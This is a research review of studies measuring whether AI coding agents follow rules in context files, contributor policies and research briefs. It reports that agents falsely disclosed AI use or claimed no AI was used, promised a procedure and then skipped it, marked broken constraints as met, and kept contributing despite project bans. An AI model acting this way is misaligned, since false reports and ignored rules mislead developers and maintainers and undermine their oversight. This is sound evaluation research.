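| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

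Agents followed rules on implementation details more often than rules on testing, the only one of these differences that remained when the researchers left out rules with few applicable commits. Rules on the development process, such as how to name branches or word commit messages, had the lowest average compliance, but only 14 of them had at least three applicable commits.

Copilot's commits complied with 66.0% of rules on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code's and 51.2% for Codex's. Copilot's gap with Claude Code passed the same check, but its gap with Codex did not. This is weak evidence that Copilot follows rules better, because the agents worked in different projects and the researchers did not adjust for the kinds of rules in each project.

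### What commits leave out

A commit shows what the agent changed but not why. If a new function in the web shop uses the logging module, the agent may have followed the rule or copied the style of the surrounding code. Commits also leave out most of the process, including whether the agent read the rule. Voria and colleagues' scripts compared whole files rather than just the changed lines, so an agent could fail a check because of a violation someone else had left in the file. Their sample is also unusual because every project had a context file. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), earlier estimates of how common these files are range from 5% of mature projects to 21.7% of projects that use agents.

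In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared the work of four coding agents with and without a context file. The agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written a context file. They attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file that an agent had generated, and with no file. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of bug fixes in popular projects. Those projects had no context files, so the agents worked only with a generated file or with none.

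Context files made little difference to whether the agents solved the tasks. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and generated files lowered it by about 2 points on the first set of tasks and 0.5 on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

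The extra cost seems to come largely from agents following the instructions in the files. With a context file, agents ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. That comparison exaggerates the file's influence, since projects whose files mention uv are also the ones set up to use it. Gloaguen and colleagues ran a better test by deleting the testing instructions from the generated files. GPT-5.2's average cost on the first set of tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, while its success rate hardly changed, going from 68.1% to 66.7%.

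Context files may still be useful even if they don't clearly improve success. The benchmark's tests check whether the program works, but a rule such as "use the logging module, never print" has other purposes. Much of what the files contain may also repeat existing documentation, since generated files improved success by 2.7 points once the researchers removed all other documentation from the projects. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain with two agents in three Python projects, though it could rule out only benefits larger than about 10 to 15 points.

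Gloaguen and colleagues looked mainly at testing, exploration and the use of named tools, and concluded that agents generally follow context files. Voria and colleagues found 60% compliance, but they covered every kind of rule they could check with a script. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since an agent that uses the right installation tool can still break a naming convention.

### Rules that agents never open

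In both of these studies, the harness normally loads the context file for the model, but many rules are in files that the harness doesn't load. Open-source projects usually have a contributor guide and a template for pull requests (proposed changes to the project). Human contributors are expected to look at both before they submit anything.

Projects often put their rules on AI use in these places, and an agent can't guess the rules because they differ between projects. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) documents that the data-analysis library pandas requires contributors to disclose their use of automated tools, while the database project ClickHouse tells them that they don't have to. FreeCAD, a design program, asks for disclosure in both the pull request and the commit message, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

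Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents find and follow such rules. They collected 455 rules from 102 open-source communities and built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, around four kinds:

- refuse: the project bans contributions made with AI;
- disclose: the contributor must say that AI helped;
- verify: the contributor must run certain checks before submitting;
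- handoff: a human must carry out a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

The benchmark has 106 issues (bug reports and similar requests) from 49 projects. For each one, the agent received a copy of the project from before the fix, with all later history removed so it could not look up the answer. It had to resolve the issue and deliver commits and a pull request description. A script and a judge model then checked the trace against the one rule the issue was meant to test.

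Without help, the four agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding issues whose rule was already in a file that the harness loads. In 242 of the 248 violations in these runs, the agent never opened the policy, so most of the violations don't show whether an agent would obey a rule it had read.

The same applies to compliance. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of unaided runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%, although both almost never opened the rules. The difference must mostly reflect each agent's default behavior. Removing the policy in τ-bench exposed the same problem.

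### Rules that are in the context

Yang and colleagues then helped the agents in three ways. In the reminder condition, they added one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. In the quotation condition, they copied the rule itself into that file, so the agent no longer had to look for it. In the feedback condition, they sent one message in the same session to each agent that had failed without help, naming the rule it had broken and asking it to fix its submission.

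The table shows the percentage of runs that complied, with counts in brackets. For feedback, the percentage includes runs that complied without help, while the brackets show how many of the failed runs the message fixed.

| Rule | Help | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | 0% (0/29) | 0% (0/29) | 0% (0/30) | 0% (0/30) |
| Refuse | Reminder | 0% (0/28) | 0% (0/29) | 3% (1/30) | 0% (0/30) |
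| Refuse | Quotation | 0% (0/27) | 0% (0/29) | 10% (3/30) | 0% (0/30) |
| Refuse | Feedback | 13% (4/27) | 7% (2/30) | 0% (0/30) | 23% (7/30) |
| Disclose | None | 23% (7/30) | 17% (5/30) | 40% (12/30) | 37% (11/30) |
| Disclose | Reminder | 14% (4/29) | 31% (9/29) | 60% (18/30) | 37% (11/30) |
| Disclose | Quotation | 20% (6/30) | 60% (18/30) | 76% (23/30) | 77% (23/30) |
| Disclose | Feedback | 81% (17/23) | 55% (11/25) | 96% (18/19) | 97% (18/19) |
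| Verify | None | 54% (14/26) | 4% (1/25) | 92% (23/25) | 42% (11/26) |
| Verify | Reminder | 48% (12/25) | 8% (2/25) | 84% (21/25) | 46% (12/26) |
| Verify | Quotation | 46% (12/26) | 8% (2/26) | 92% (23/25) | 42% (11/26) |
| Verify | Feedback | 97% (13/14) | 100% (27/27) | 100% (2/2) | 90% (16/19) |
| Handoff | None | 0% (0/9) | 0% (0/9) | 0% (0/9) | 0% (0/10) |
| Handoff | Reminder or quotation | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |
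| Handoff | Feedback | 33% (3/9) | 0% (0/9) | 0% (0/9) | 0% (0/10) |

Not having read the disclosure rule was a large part of why agents broke it. Quoting the rule roughly doubled compliance for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more than tripled it for GPT-5.3-Codex, but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the remaining failures were false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes credited their work to Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. A check that only looked for a disclosure would have passed the work falsely credited to Claude.

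For verification, by contrast, neither the reminder nor the quotation had a noticeable effect, but one message pointing out the violation afterward fixed nearly every failure. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 2 of 26 runs with the rule quoted in its context, and in all 27 runs that received feedback. The harness had loaded the rule and the model could evidently follow it, but it rarely did so before that message.

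Agents also rarely obeyed bans that were in their context. With the ban quoted, they refused in 3 of 116 runs, and after feedback they withdrew their work in 13 of 117. The claim in the paper's abstract that agents never refused under any condition is therefore slightly too strong. Agents probably also had the handoff rules in their context when they broke them in all 37 unaided runs. For 19 of the 106 issues, the rule was already in a file the harness loads, and Yang and colleagues ran these without a reminder or quotation. The published run counts suggest that nearly all of the handoff issues were among these 19.

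Yang and colleagues found that agents broke rules that were in their context, but did not ask the agents to restate those rules at the moment they broke them. This is a weaker finding than knows-but-violates, which requires evidence that the agent could restate the rule it was breaking.

### Extending work and undoing it

Yang and colleagues argue that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist instructions that undo it. An agent can run a check or add a disclosure and keep its finished code, but obeying a ban means discarding that code. They also argue that more capable models resist more strongly because those models are better at finishing tasks.

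The samples are small, so a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and 0 out of 9 with one as high as 33.6%. But feedback repaired 16 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 19 verification failures and only 7 of its 30 violations of a ban, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The claim about capability has much less support. Yang and colleagues compare GPT-5.5, which withdrew its work in 0 of 30 runs, with the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex, which withdrew its work in 2 of 30. If two withdrawals were distributed at random among those 60 runs, both would come from the same agent about half the time. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that refused when the ban was merely quoted.

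Reluctance to undo work is also a doubtful explanation. In the quotation condition, the ban was in the context before the agents had written anything, and they still almost never refused. A simpler explanation is that the user had asked for the fix. A ban conflicts directly with that request, while a rule on disclosure or checks does not. This fits OctoBench's results, where agents usually followed the user when the user's instructions conflicted with the project's context file. An agent might also reasonably think that a local fix doesn't violate a ban on contributions. The test environment had no connection to the real project, and a person would still have had to submit the pull request.

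The feedback condition fits Yang and colleagues' reading better, because there the agent usually kept its work even after a direct request to withdraw it. But the agent still had two opposing requests in one session. Yang and colleagues did not try two tests that could help separate the explanations. The first is to ask an agent to delete a feature it has just written, with no ban involved. If it complied readily, undoing work would not be the obstacle. The second is to give the agent a rule that requires an extra step the user has asked it to skip.

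### When agents obey and the code fails

Following a rule can also make the task itself harder. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, measured this by giving agents the same programming task with more and more rules about how to structure the code. (The "decay" in the title comes from adding rules and has nothing to do with the length of the session.)

The task was to build the server side of a blogging site, with 19 operations such as posting an article or following a user. Every version named a web framework, a library that handles the routine parts of a web application. Versions could also include up to three structural rules: divide the code into four layers, each in its own folder; store the data in a particular database; and access that database through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects. Eight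 frameworks and ten combinations of rules gave 80 tasks, though some of the more expensive models attempted only 16. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times. A fixed set of 291 checks tested whether the site worked, and a run that broke a structural rule scored zero.

The table gives the average share of checks passed by some of the stronger agents. Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands are the harnesses.

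| Agent | No structural rules | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

The eight agents that passed more than half of the checks without structural rules lost an average of 30 points. The decline was not always steady. GPT-5.2's score recovered when the third rule was added, perhaps because naming the ORM clarified how the program should handle its data. Scores are again much lower when a run must pass every check to count as a success. The best agent in the table did so in 41.7% of runs without structural rules and in 8.3% with all three.

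The agents lost these points mostly by writing code that didn't work, and seldom by breaking the structural rules. When Dente and colleagues removed the penalty for violations, no agent's score at any level rose by more than 2.7 points. They classified the failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent and found that about 71% failed because of errors in the program's logic and only 1% because of a structural violation. The scripts that checked the rules were lenient, so they may have missed some violations. For instance, a program that loaded the required ORM could pass without using it for every query.

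Requiring a specific database lowered scores the most, by an average of 19.3 points for PostgreSQL and 14.3 for SQLite, compared with 9.1 for the four layers and less than 2 for an ORM. This suggests that the database rules hurt largely because they add work. Without such a rule, an agent can store the data more simply, perhaps in the program's memory, and then has no database queries to get wrong. Faulty queries and database crashes made up nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors.

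Performance also depended heavily on the framework. Averaged over three models in both harnesses, agents passed about half of the checks with Express (51.4%), Koa (50.7%) and Flask (49.3%), but only about a quarter with Django (25.4%) and FastAPI (24.2%). Dente and colleagues attribute this to how much each framework does by convention. Express, Koa and Flask do little that the program doesn't spell out, whereas Django finds and connects parts of the program automatically, and FastAPI decides which input to accept from the types the programmer declares. Code can therefore look correct and still fail because of a default that appears nowhere in it. For example, Fastify, another framework, rejects certain requests if their body is empty, and this default caused half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors in Mini-SWE-Agent.

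The explanation doesn't fit every case. Hono is about as minimal as Express but had the lowest average, at 18.5%. Dente and colleagues suspect this is because Hono needs an extra component to run in their test environment and because models saw few examples of it in training. With FastAPI, Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63.1% of the checks in one harness and 28.9% in the other, so a framework's conventions can't be the only factor.

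## When an agent breaks a rule, has it forgotten the rule?

A developer who finds a stray `print` in the gift-note code might assume the agent had forgotten the logging rule by step 14. The developer can check this by asking a copy of the session to restate the rule at that step.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) did this in more than 1,500 conversations, though with research plans rather than code.

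### Measuring recall and compliance in the same conversation

Kruthof's benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts the size of measles outbreaks in US counties. The study must cover at least 20 counties with measles cases and leave out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and it may not simulate the spread of the disease.

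A model reads the brief and writes a proposal under one of four conditions:

- single answer: the model writes one proposal and the run ends;
- neutral: over six turns, the user mostly just writes "Continue.";
- pressure: over six turns, the user asks for a plan that is more novel, has a clearer mechanism and includes "one more component";
- checkpointed: the same pressure, with two extra turns that send the model back to the brief.

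In every condition, the system prompt tells the model to track the constraints, refuse any change that would break one, and end each answer with a checklist. Seven models attempted each brief twice in each condition, which gave 2,116 usable runs.

After each of the first five turns of a longer conversation, Kruthof's software copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to repeat the constraints and banned moves word for word. The answer never entered the original. A judge model later scored the final proposal from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the proposal fully respects every constraint, 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and 2 means it clearly violates one.

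A run counts as knows-but-violates if the restatement after turn 5 was at least 80% correct and the proposal scored below 4. Restatements were 97.3% correct on average, and all 1,423 complete ones passed the 80% mark. The low restatement scores came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit, and it scored 100% when Kruthof raised the limit. The 80% condition therefore excludes almost no runs, and the knows-but-violates rate is in effect the share of proposals that scored below 4.

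Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all seven models. The last two columns come from a separate check in which Claude Opus 4.6 marked each constraint individually.

| Model | Knows-but-violates under pressure, Opus 4.6 as judge | Same, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not fully met, single answer | Constraints not fully met, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
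| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |

### Why the restatement does not test memory

The brief was still in the context window when the model restated it, so the model only had to copy it. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of that window, so no part of the brief had dropped out. Kruthof describes the restatement as a test of whether the constraints are still legible and the model can reproduce them on demand. Near-perfect recall therefore rules out only the possibility that the rule was missing or unreadable.

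Kruthof's worked example, a run of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the measles brief, shows that a model can break a rule it can still state correctly. In its first answer, the model set the minimum population at 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. It repeated the wrong number in every later checklist and marked the constraint as met each time. Yet in the copied conversation after turn 5, the model gave the correct figure of 10,000.

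The model in this example may not have knowingly set the rule aside. It made the mistake in its first answer, before the user had applied any pressure. Its restatements after turns 2 and 4 also gave the wrong figure, so its recall of this constraint was unreliable. By then the context held the brief's number and several copies of the model's own mistake, and the model may have been repeating its earlier text and so acting on a false premise.

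### Stretched rules and violated rules

"Violates" is too strong a word for most of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6, as judge, gave 91.1% of the knows-but-violates runs a score of 3, which means the proposal stretched a constraint or left unclear how it would handle one. GPT-5.4, as judge, gave about two thirds of them that score.

The choice of judge matters so much because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were either 3 or 4, right at the cutoff. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower on average, which pushed many of them below 4. But the two judges measured nearly the same effect of pressure. Compared with a single answer, pressure lowered the average score by 0.32 points according to Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.34 according to GPT-5.4. Kruthof's evidence that pressure weakens compliance is therefore much firmer than any particular knows-but-violates rate.

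All-or-nothing scoring also raises the rate, as described earlier. Even Llama-3.3-70B fully met about 85% of individual constraints under pressure. But the scoring can't fully explain the high rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.2% of individual constraints, and since no brief has more than eight, at most half of its proposals can have contained a missed one (8 × 6.2% ≈ 50%). Yet Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, scored 75% of Sonnet's proposals below 4 when it rated each as a whole. The judge was evidently stricter when rating whole proposals than when checking individual constraints.

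Human raters found more serious problems. Four people, including Kruthof, checked 109 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Based on the median of three ratings for each constraint, they found a clear violation in 2 of 26 single answers (7.7%) and in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure (36.6%). The main judge scores flagged only 5 of the 30 proposals in which the raters found a violation, possibly because the judge read each model's closing checklist, which Kruthof had hidden from the raters.

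Since recall was nearly perfect throughout, the human raters' figure is probably the best estimate of how often a model under pressure clearly broke a rule it could restate, but it is rough. With 41 proposals, the true rate could be from about 24% to 52%. The raters also differed widely in strictness. One flagged 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, and another flagged 86 in a different set.

The models' own checklists did not help find violations. The constraint-by-constraint check flagged 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models had stretched or broken a constraint. The model included the constraint in its final checklist in 229 of these cases and never marked it as unmet. It acknowledged departing from the brief in only 2 cases, although the system prompt had told it to object to any such change. Some of the 282 may not be real departures. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 50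 of them using only the constraints and the final message, it confirmed 6, rejected 19 and could not decide on 25.

### Changing only the user's requests

Models broke constraints they could recall more often in the pressure condition than in the neutral one, although both conditions had the same brief and number of turns, and recall was near perfect in both. If forgetting caused the violations, the two conditions should have given similar results. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the knows-but-violates rate rose from 52.6% in the neutral condition to 93.4% under pressure for Llama-3.3-70B, from 27.6% to 76.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 24.0% to 55.4% for Qwen3-235B, and only from 3.9% to 7.9% for GPT-5.4.

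The change also came early. Kruthof had the judge score each turn separately for two of the models. The share of Flash-Lite's proposals scoring below 4 rose from 42.1% after turn 1 to 78.9% after turn 2, the first request for more novelty, and reached 86.8% after turn 5.

Returning to the brief at the two checkpoints helped some models. The rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%). In another test, a second model watched the conversation and named any constraint that the proposal was clearly violating. This lowered Flash-Lite's rate to 50.0% but produced no detectable change in the other three models tested. If the models had simply lost track of the constraints, these reminders should have helped more.

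Perhaps the models prioritized the latest request over the brief. Kruthof doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models responded so differently to identical requests. But this variation is weak evidence, since models may also differ in how much weight they give to the latest request. Some proposals fell short without any such request, which is a stronger objection. Across all seven models, about a third of single answers scored below 4.

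DriftBench provides little evidence about code. Kruthof chose research planning because broken code often fails a test, but no test exposes a plan that exceeds its budget. In a small pilot with ten coding briefs and three models, Flash-Lite had a knows-but-violates rate of 80%, close to its rate on research plans. But it also scored below 4 on 19 of 20 single answers, so pressure had not caused the problem. No coding run contained a clear violation, and Kruthof does not claim that the finding extends to code.

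### Promises and tool calls

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what tool-using agents promised with what they did. One task in its benchmark, BS-Bench, has 50 files, some containing planted errors. The user wants the agent to open each file individually, as an auditor might, but the agent also has a tool that processes many files in one call. The record of tool calls shows which method the agent chose.

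Shin defines the compliance gap as

CG = VCR − ACR

where VCR, the verbal compliance rate, is the share of sessions in which the agent says that it follows the procedure, and ACR, the actual compliance rate, is the share in which its tool calls show that it did. Sessions in which the agent both said so and did so cancel out, which leaves

CG = P(said it but didn't do it) − P(did it but didn't say it).

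The gap can therefore be zero even when many agents broke their promises, if an equal number complied without promising to. A gap of 100 points is possible only if every agent promised to comply and none did. Shin reports a 100-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but used the batch tool each time. Across six models, at least 90% of the agents agreed, but none opened the files individually in the 60 sessions with the default prompt.

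The table shows the average share of files that each model opened individually under the default prompt and three variants. The quoted words are Shin's short descriptions of the prompts.

| Model | Default: "check these files" | "do NOT batch read" | "deadline tomorrow" | "as a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
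| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

The 0% result depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. It is also unclear from Shin's description whether the default prompt included the instruction to open files one at a time. If the user had only written "check these files", using the batch tool would not have broken any instruction. The agents' promises suggest that the instruction was included, but then it is strange that mentioning a deadline raised compliance from 0% to 100% in three models, since a deadline gives no reason to work more slowly.

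When Shin removed the batch tool, the share of files opened individually rose from 0% to an average of 74.7% across three models (100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 24% for Llama 3.3 70B). This shows that two of the models could follow the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that they were willing to, because there was hardly any other way to do the task without the batch tool. One correction during the session restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it with the default prompt, which is better evidence that the models hadn't lost the instruction. Yang and colleagues similarly found that one message about skipped checks fixed nearly every failure.

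A convenient shortcut can't be the only cause. Agents had no batch tool in another BS-Bench task, which required them to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. They followed this order in only 4% of sessions. When the procedure was to record a reason for each decision, they complied in 97%. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards detailed explanations but not the order in which an agent works. This explanation is plausible, but Shin inferred the rewards from the results rather than measuring them.

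BS-Bench has a single author and ran each setting five to ten times. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the agents that developers use now, so the 0% is weak evidence about current agents.

### What the two theorems prove

Shin also offers two theorems, one to show that the gap is inevitable and the other to show that nobody can detect it from text alone.

The inevitability theorem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. It assumes that the reward depends only on the text, that the user cares about the agent's actions, and that the same text can accompany different actions. Shin concludes that VCR must exceed ACR on average.

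The theorem shows that rewarding text alone permits a compliance gap, but not that it makes one inevitable. Under its three assumptions, an agent that opens 50 files and an agent that batches them earn the same reward if they write the same report, so training gives neither an advantage. The proof also includes an agent that earns the maximum reward and behaves better. To explain why a gap would actually appear, Shin adds that agents tend towards whatever takes the least effort, a separate claim about training that doesn't follow from the assumptions. Shin's own results include models that complied fully when the prompt was explicit.

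The assumption about rewards also fails if a developer rewards an agent for code that passes tests, since whether the code passes depends on what the agent did. The general worry would remain, because the agent would get the same reward however it made the code pass.

The theorem on detection uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. It says that no analysis of a message can extract information that the message doesn't contain. Let Y be the agent's text and B its behavior, and define

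D = B − E[B | Y]

where E[B | Y] is the best prediction of the behavior from the text. D is then the part of the behavior that this prediction misses. Shin assumes that D is statistically independent of Y and concludes that no reader of the text, human or machine, can learn anything about D.

For a yes-or-no measure such as compliance, that assumption already contains the result. Suppose agents comply in 80% of sessions where the report mentions details from every file, and in 20% of the others. D is then 0.2 or −0.8 in the first group and 0.8 or −0.2 in the second. Its possible values depend on the text, so D is not independent of the text, and a reader who used those details to judge compliance would be right 80% of the time. D is independent of the text only if compliance is equally likely whatever the report says, or if the report fully determines whether the agent complied. Leaving aside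 the second case, where there is nothing left to detect, the theorem's assumption means that the text carries no information about compliance, so it follows trivially that nobody can find any.

Shin's rating experiment suggests that these reports carried little such information. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions without the tool calls and sorted them into genuine, partial and false compliance. The majority correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Guessing would have got about five right, so the raters probably shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like. Six language models averaged 40% to 53% on the same task, while answering "genuine" every time would have scored about 52%. The advice to check the trace instead of the agent's report is sound even without the theorem.

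### Saying that the work is finished

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch in more recent agents. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, they asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. They used 50 short algorithms and 10 larger student programs, all in Java and already in good condition. A language model played a developer who asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change or why. Most measures of code quality improved after the first turn and then levelled off.

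The agents made edits in all but 454 of 3,000 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, at turn 3.24 on average, while the three GPT models usually continued to the end or close to it. But Claude Opus 4.8 soon started editing again, and after its first stop it changed an average of 6.69 times as many lines as the original program contained.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often agents edited the code in turns where they said that no further change was needed. On the algorithms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 36.0% of those turns, Claude Opus 4.8 in 24.3%, GPT-5.4 in 16.0%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in 4.0% each. On the student programs, Claude Opus 4.8 did it in 71.7% of those turns.

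These rates depend on a program that searched the agents' messages and reasoning for certain phrases. Jiang and colleagues tuned it to recognise turns without edits, and 72% of the turns it flagged contained no edits. They count the other 28%, about 167 turns, as errors when they assess the program and as contradictions when they assess the agents. Some were probably real contradictions. Others may have been messages such as "the code is already well structured, so I only renamed two variables", which are consistent with a small edit. Somebody would have to read these turns to count each kind.

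The study doesn't test rule-breaking, because no rule told the agents to stop and those that kept editing were doing what the user asked. It does suggest that an agent's stated judgment, even in the same turn, poorly predicts its next action when the user has asked for something else. Claude Code behaved similarly when a project's instruction file contradicted the project's code, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026). It pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the outdated file.

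### Rules that a model can restate but doesn't use

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model follows a rule that it can't state. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that learned to leave certain ingredients out of recipes through extra training rather than a written instruction. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked to list the ingredients it avoided, it named an average of 0.16 out of five, down from 0.48 before the training.

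Forgetting, in the sense that the rule is no longer available to the model, can't explain the DriftBench results. Two other explanations remain. The model may consider the rule but prioritize something else, such as the user's latest request. Or it may fail to consider the rule while working on the task, even though it could state the rule if asked. Asking the model to restate the rule can't reveal this second kind of failure, which resembles the missed reminders that Zhang and colleagues found in TriggerBench.

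The effect of pressure in DriftBench fits both explanations, because a request for one more component competes with a budget limit and also gives the model more to do. Mittal found that extra work can lower compliance even without a conflict, as when a model has to solve an arithmetic problem while following a formatting rule. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end an answer and hardly at all for rules to avoid something. We would expect this if models sometimes fail to act on a rule at the right moment, because a rule about the ending applies only once the other work is done.

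The successful corrections in BS-Bench don't show whether the agent had forgotten the rule, because a correction both brings up the rule and becomes the user's latest request. An experiment could vary the two separately. Just before the agent writes the function that reports a failure, the harness could insert a neutral statement of the logging rule, in some sessions with a competing request from the user and in others without one. If the reminder made the agent comply even when there was a competing request, the agent had probably failed to apply the rule unprompted. If the reminder worked only without that request, the agent was more likely giving the request priority.

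## Does compliance fade as a session gets longer?

By step 38 of the gift-note task, the agent has written much more code than it had at step 14, and its context window holds much more text. The developer may also have sent more messages and added more rules. Turns, tokens, rules and finished work usually grow together, so a drop in compliance late in a session doesn't show which of them caused it. Compliance does usually drop, but studies that keep some of the four constant suggest that it doesn't drop at a single rate. The size of the drop depends on the model, the task, and whether the rule is still in the context.

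### Sessions in which everything grows

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets all four grow at once, as they do in ordinary use. Agents build 100 software projects over 5 to 10 turns each (7 on average), where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Each project starts with a context file of up to eight rules. In every turn, the user asks for new features and adds or changes up to two rules. Each rule applies until the user replaces it. About 13 rules apply in a typical turn. The benchmark counts a rule once for every turn where it applies, which gives about 91 per project.

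After each turn, a script or a judge agent (a model that can open and run the project) checked every rule. These checks agreed with human reviewers about 92% of the time. The table shows per-rule and all-rules success, in percent, for six of the eleven models, all running in Claude Code.

| Model | Per-rule, turns 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | All-rules, turns 1–2 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
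| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 27.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 74.9 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 58.2 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 67.7 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73.3 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 67.8 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 49.7 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

Even GLM-5.2, which had the highest average, broke about 20% of the rules. Nine of the eleven models obeyed every rule in fewer than 10% of their turns.

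Later turns have more rules, which lowers all-rules success by itself. Per-rule success also fell for every model, but part of this drop may come from how the benchmark works. The scripts receive the whole project, so a violation the agent left in turn 2 can count again in turn 7. A rule that every code file must contain exactly four comment lines also gets harder to satisfy as files accumulate. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10, so the last column covers a different set of projects from the first.

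Agents followed rules in the context file better than rules in the user's messages, partly because the user never changed the context file's rules, which made them easier to track. Placement also mattered. When Wen and colleagues moved the same rules into the system prompt or the first user message for 30 projects, agents usually followed them best in the context file. Rules that the user changed were harder to follow than new ones, probably because the old version stays in the conversation. If a developer switches the web shop to a different logging module, the context then holds two logging instructions, and the agent has to work out which one still applies.

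Wen and colleagues also checked whether the finished programs worked, which OctoBench did not do. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2% of the required functions and obeyed 78.6% of the rules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered 66.5% of the functions and obeyed 71.0% of the rules. Of the six models with both scores, four did better on functions and two did better on rules, but all six were more likely to deliver every function than to obey every rule.

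### Sessions in which only the work grows

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) kept the number of turns and rules fixed. Each of 1,650 Claude Code sessions consisted of a single request. The context file told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents have no reason to add this comment unprompted, and in sessions without a context file, none of the 1,669 functions had it.

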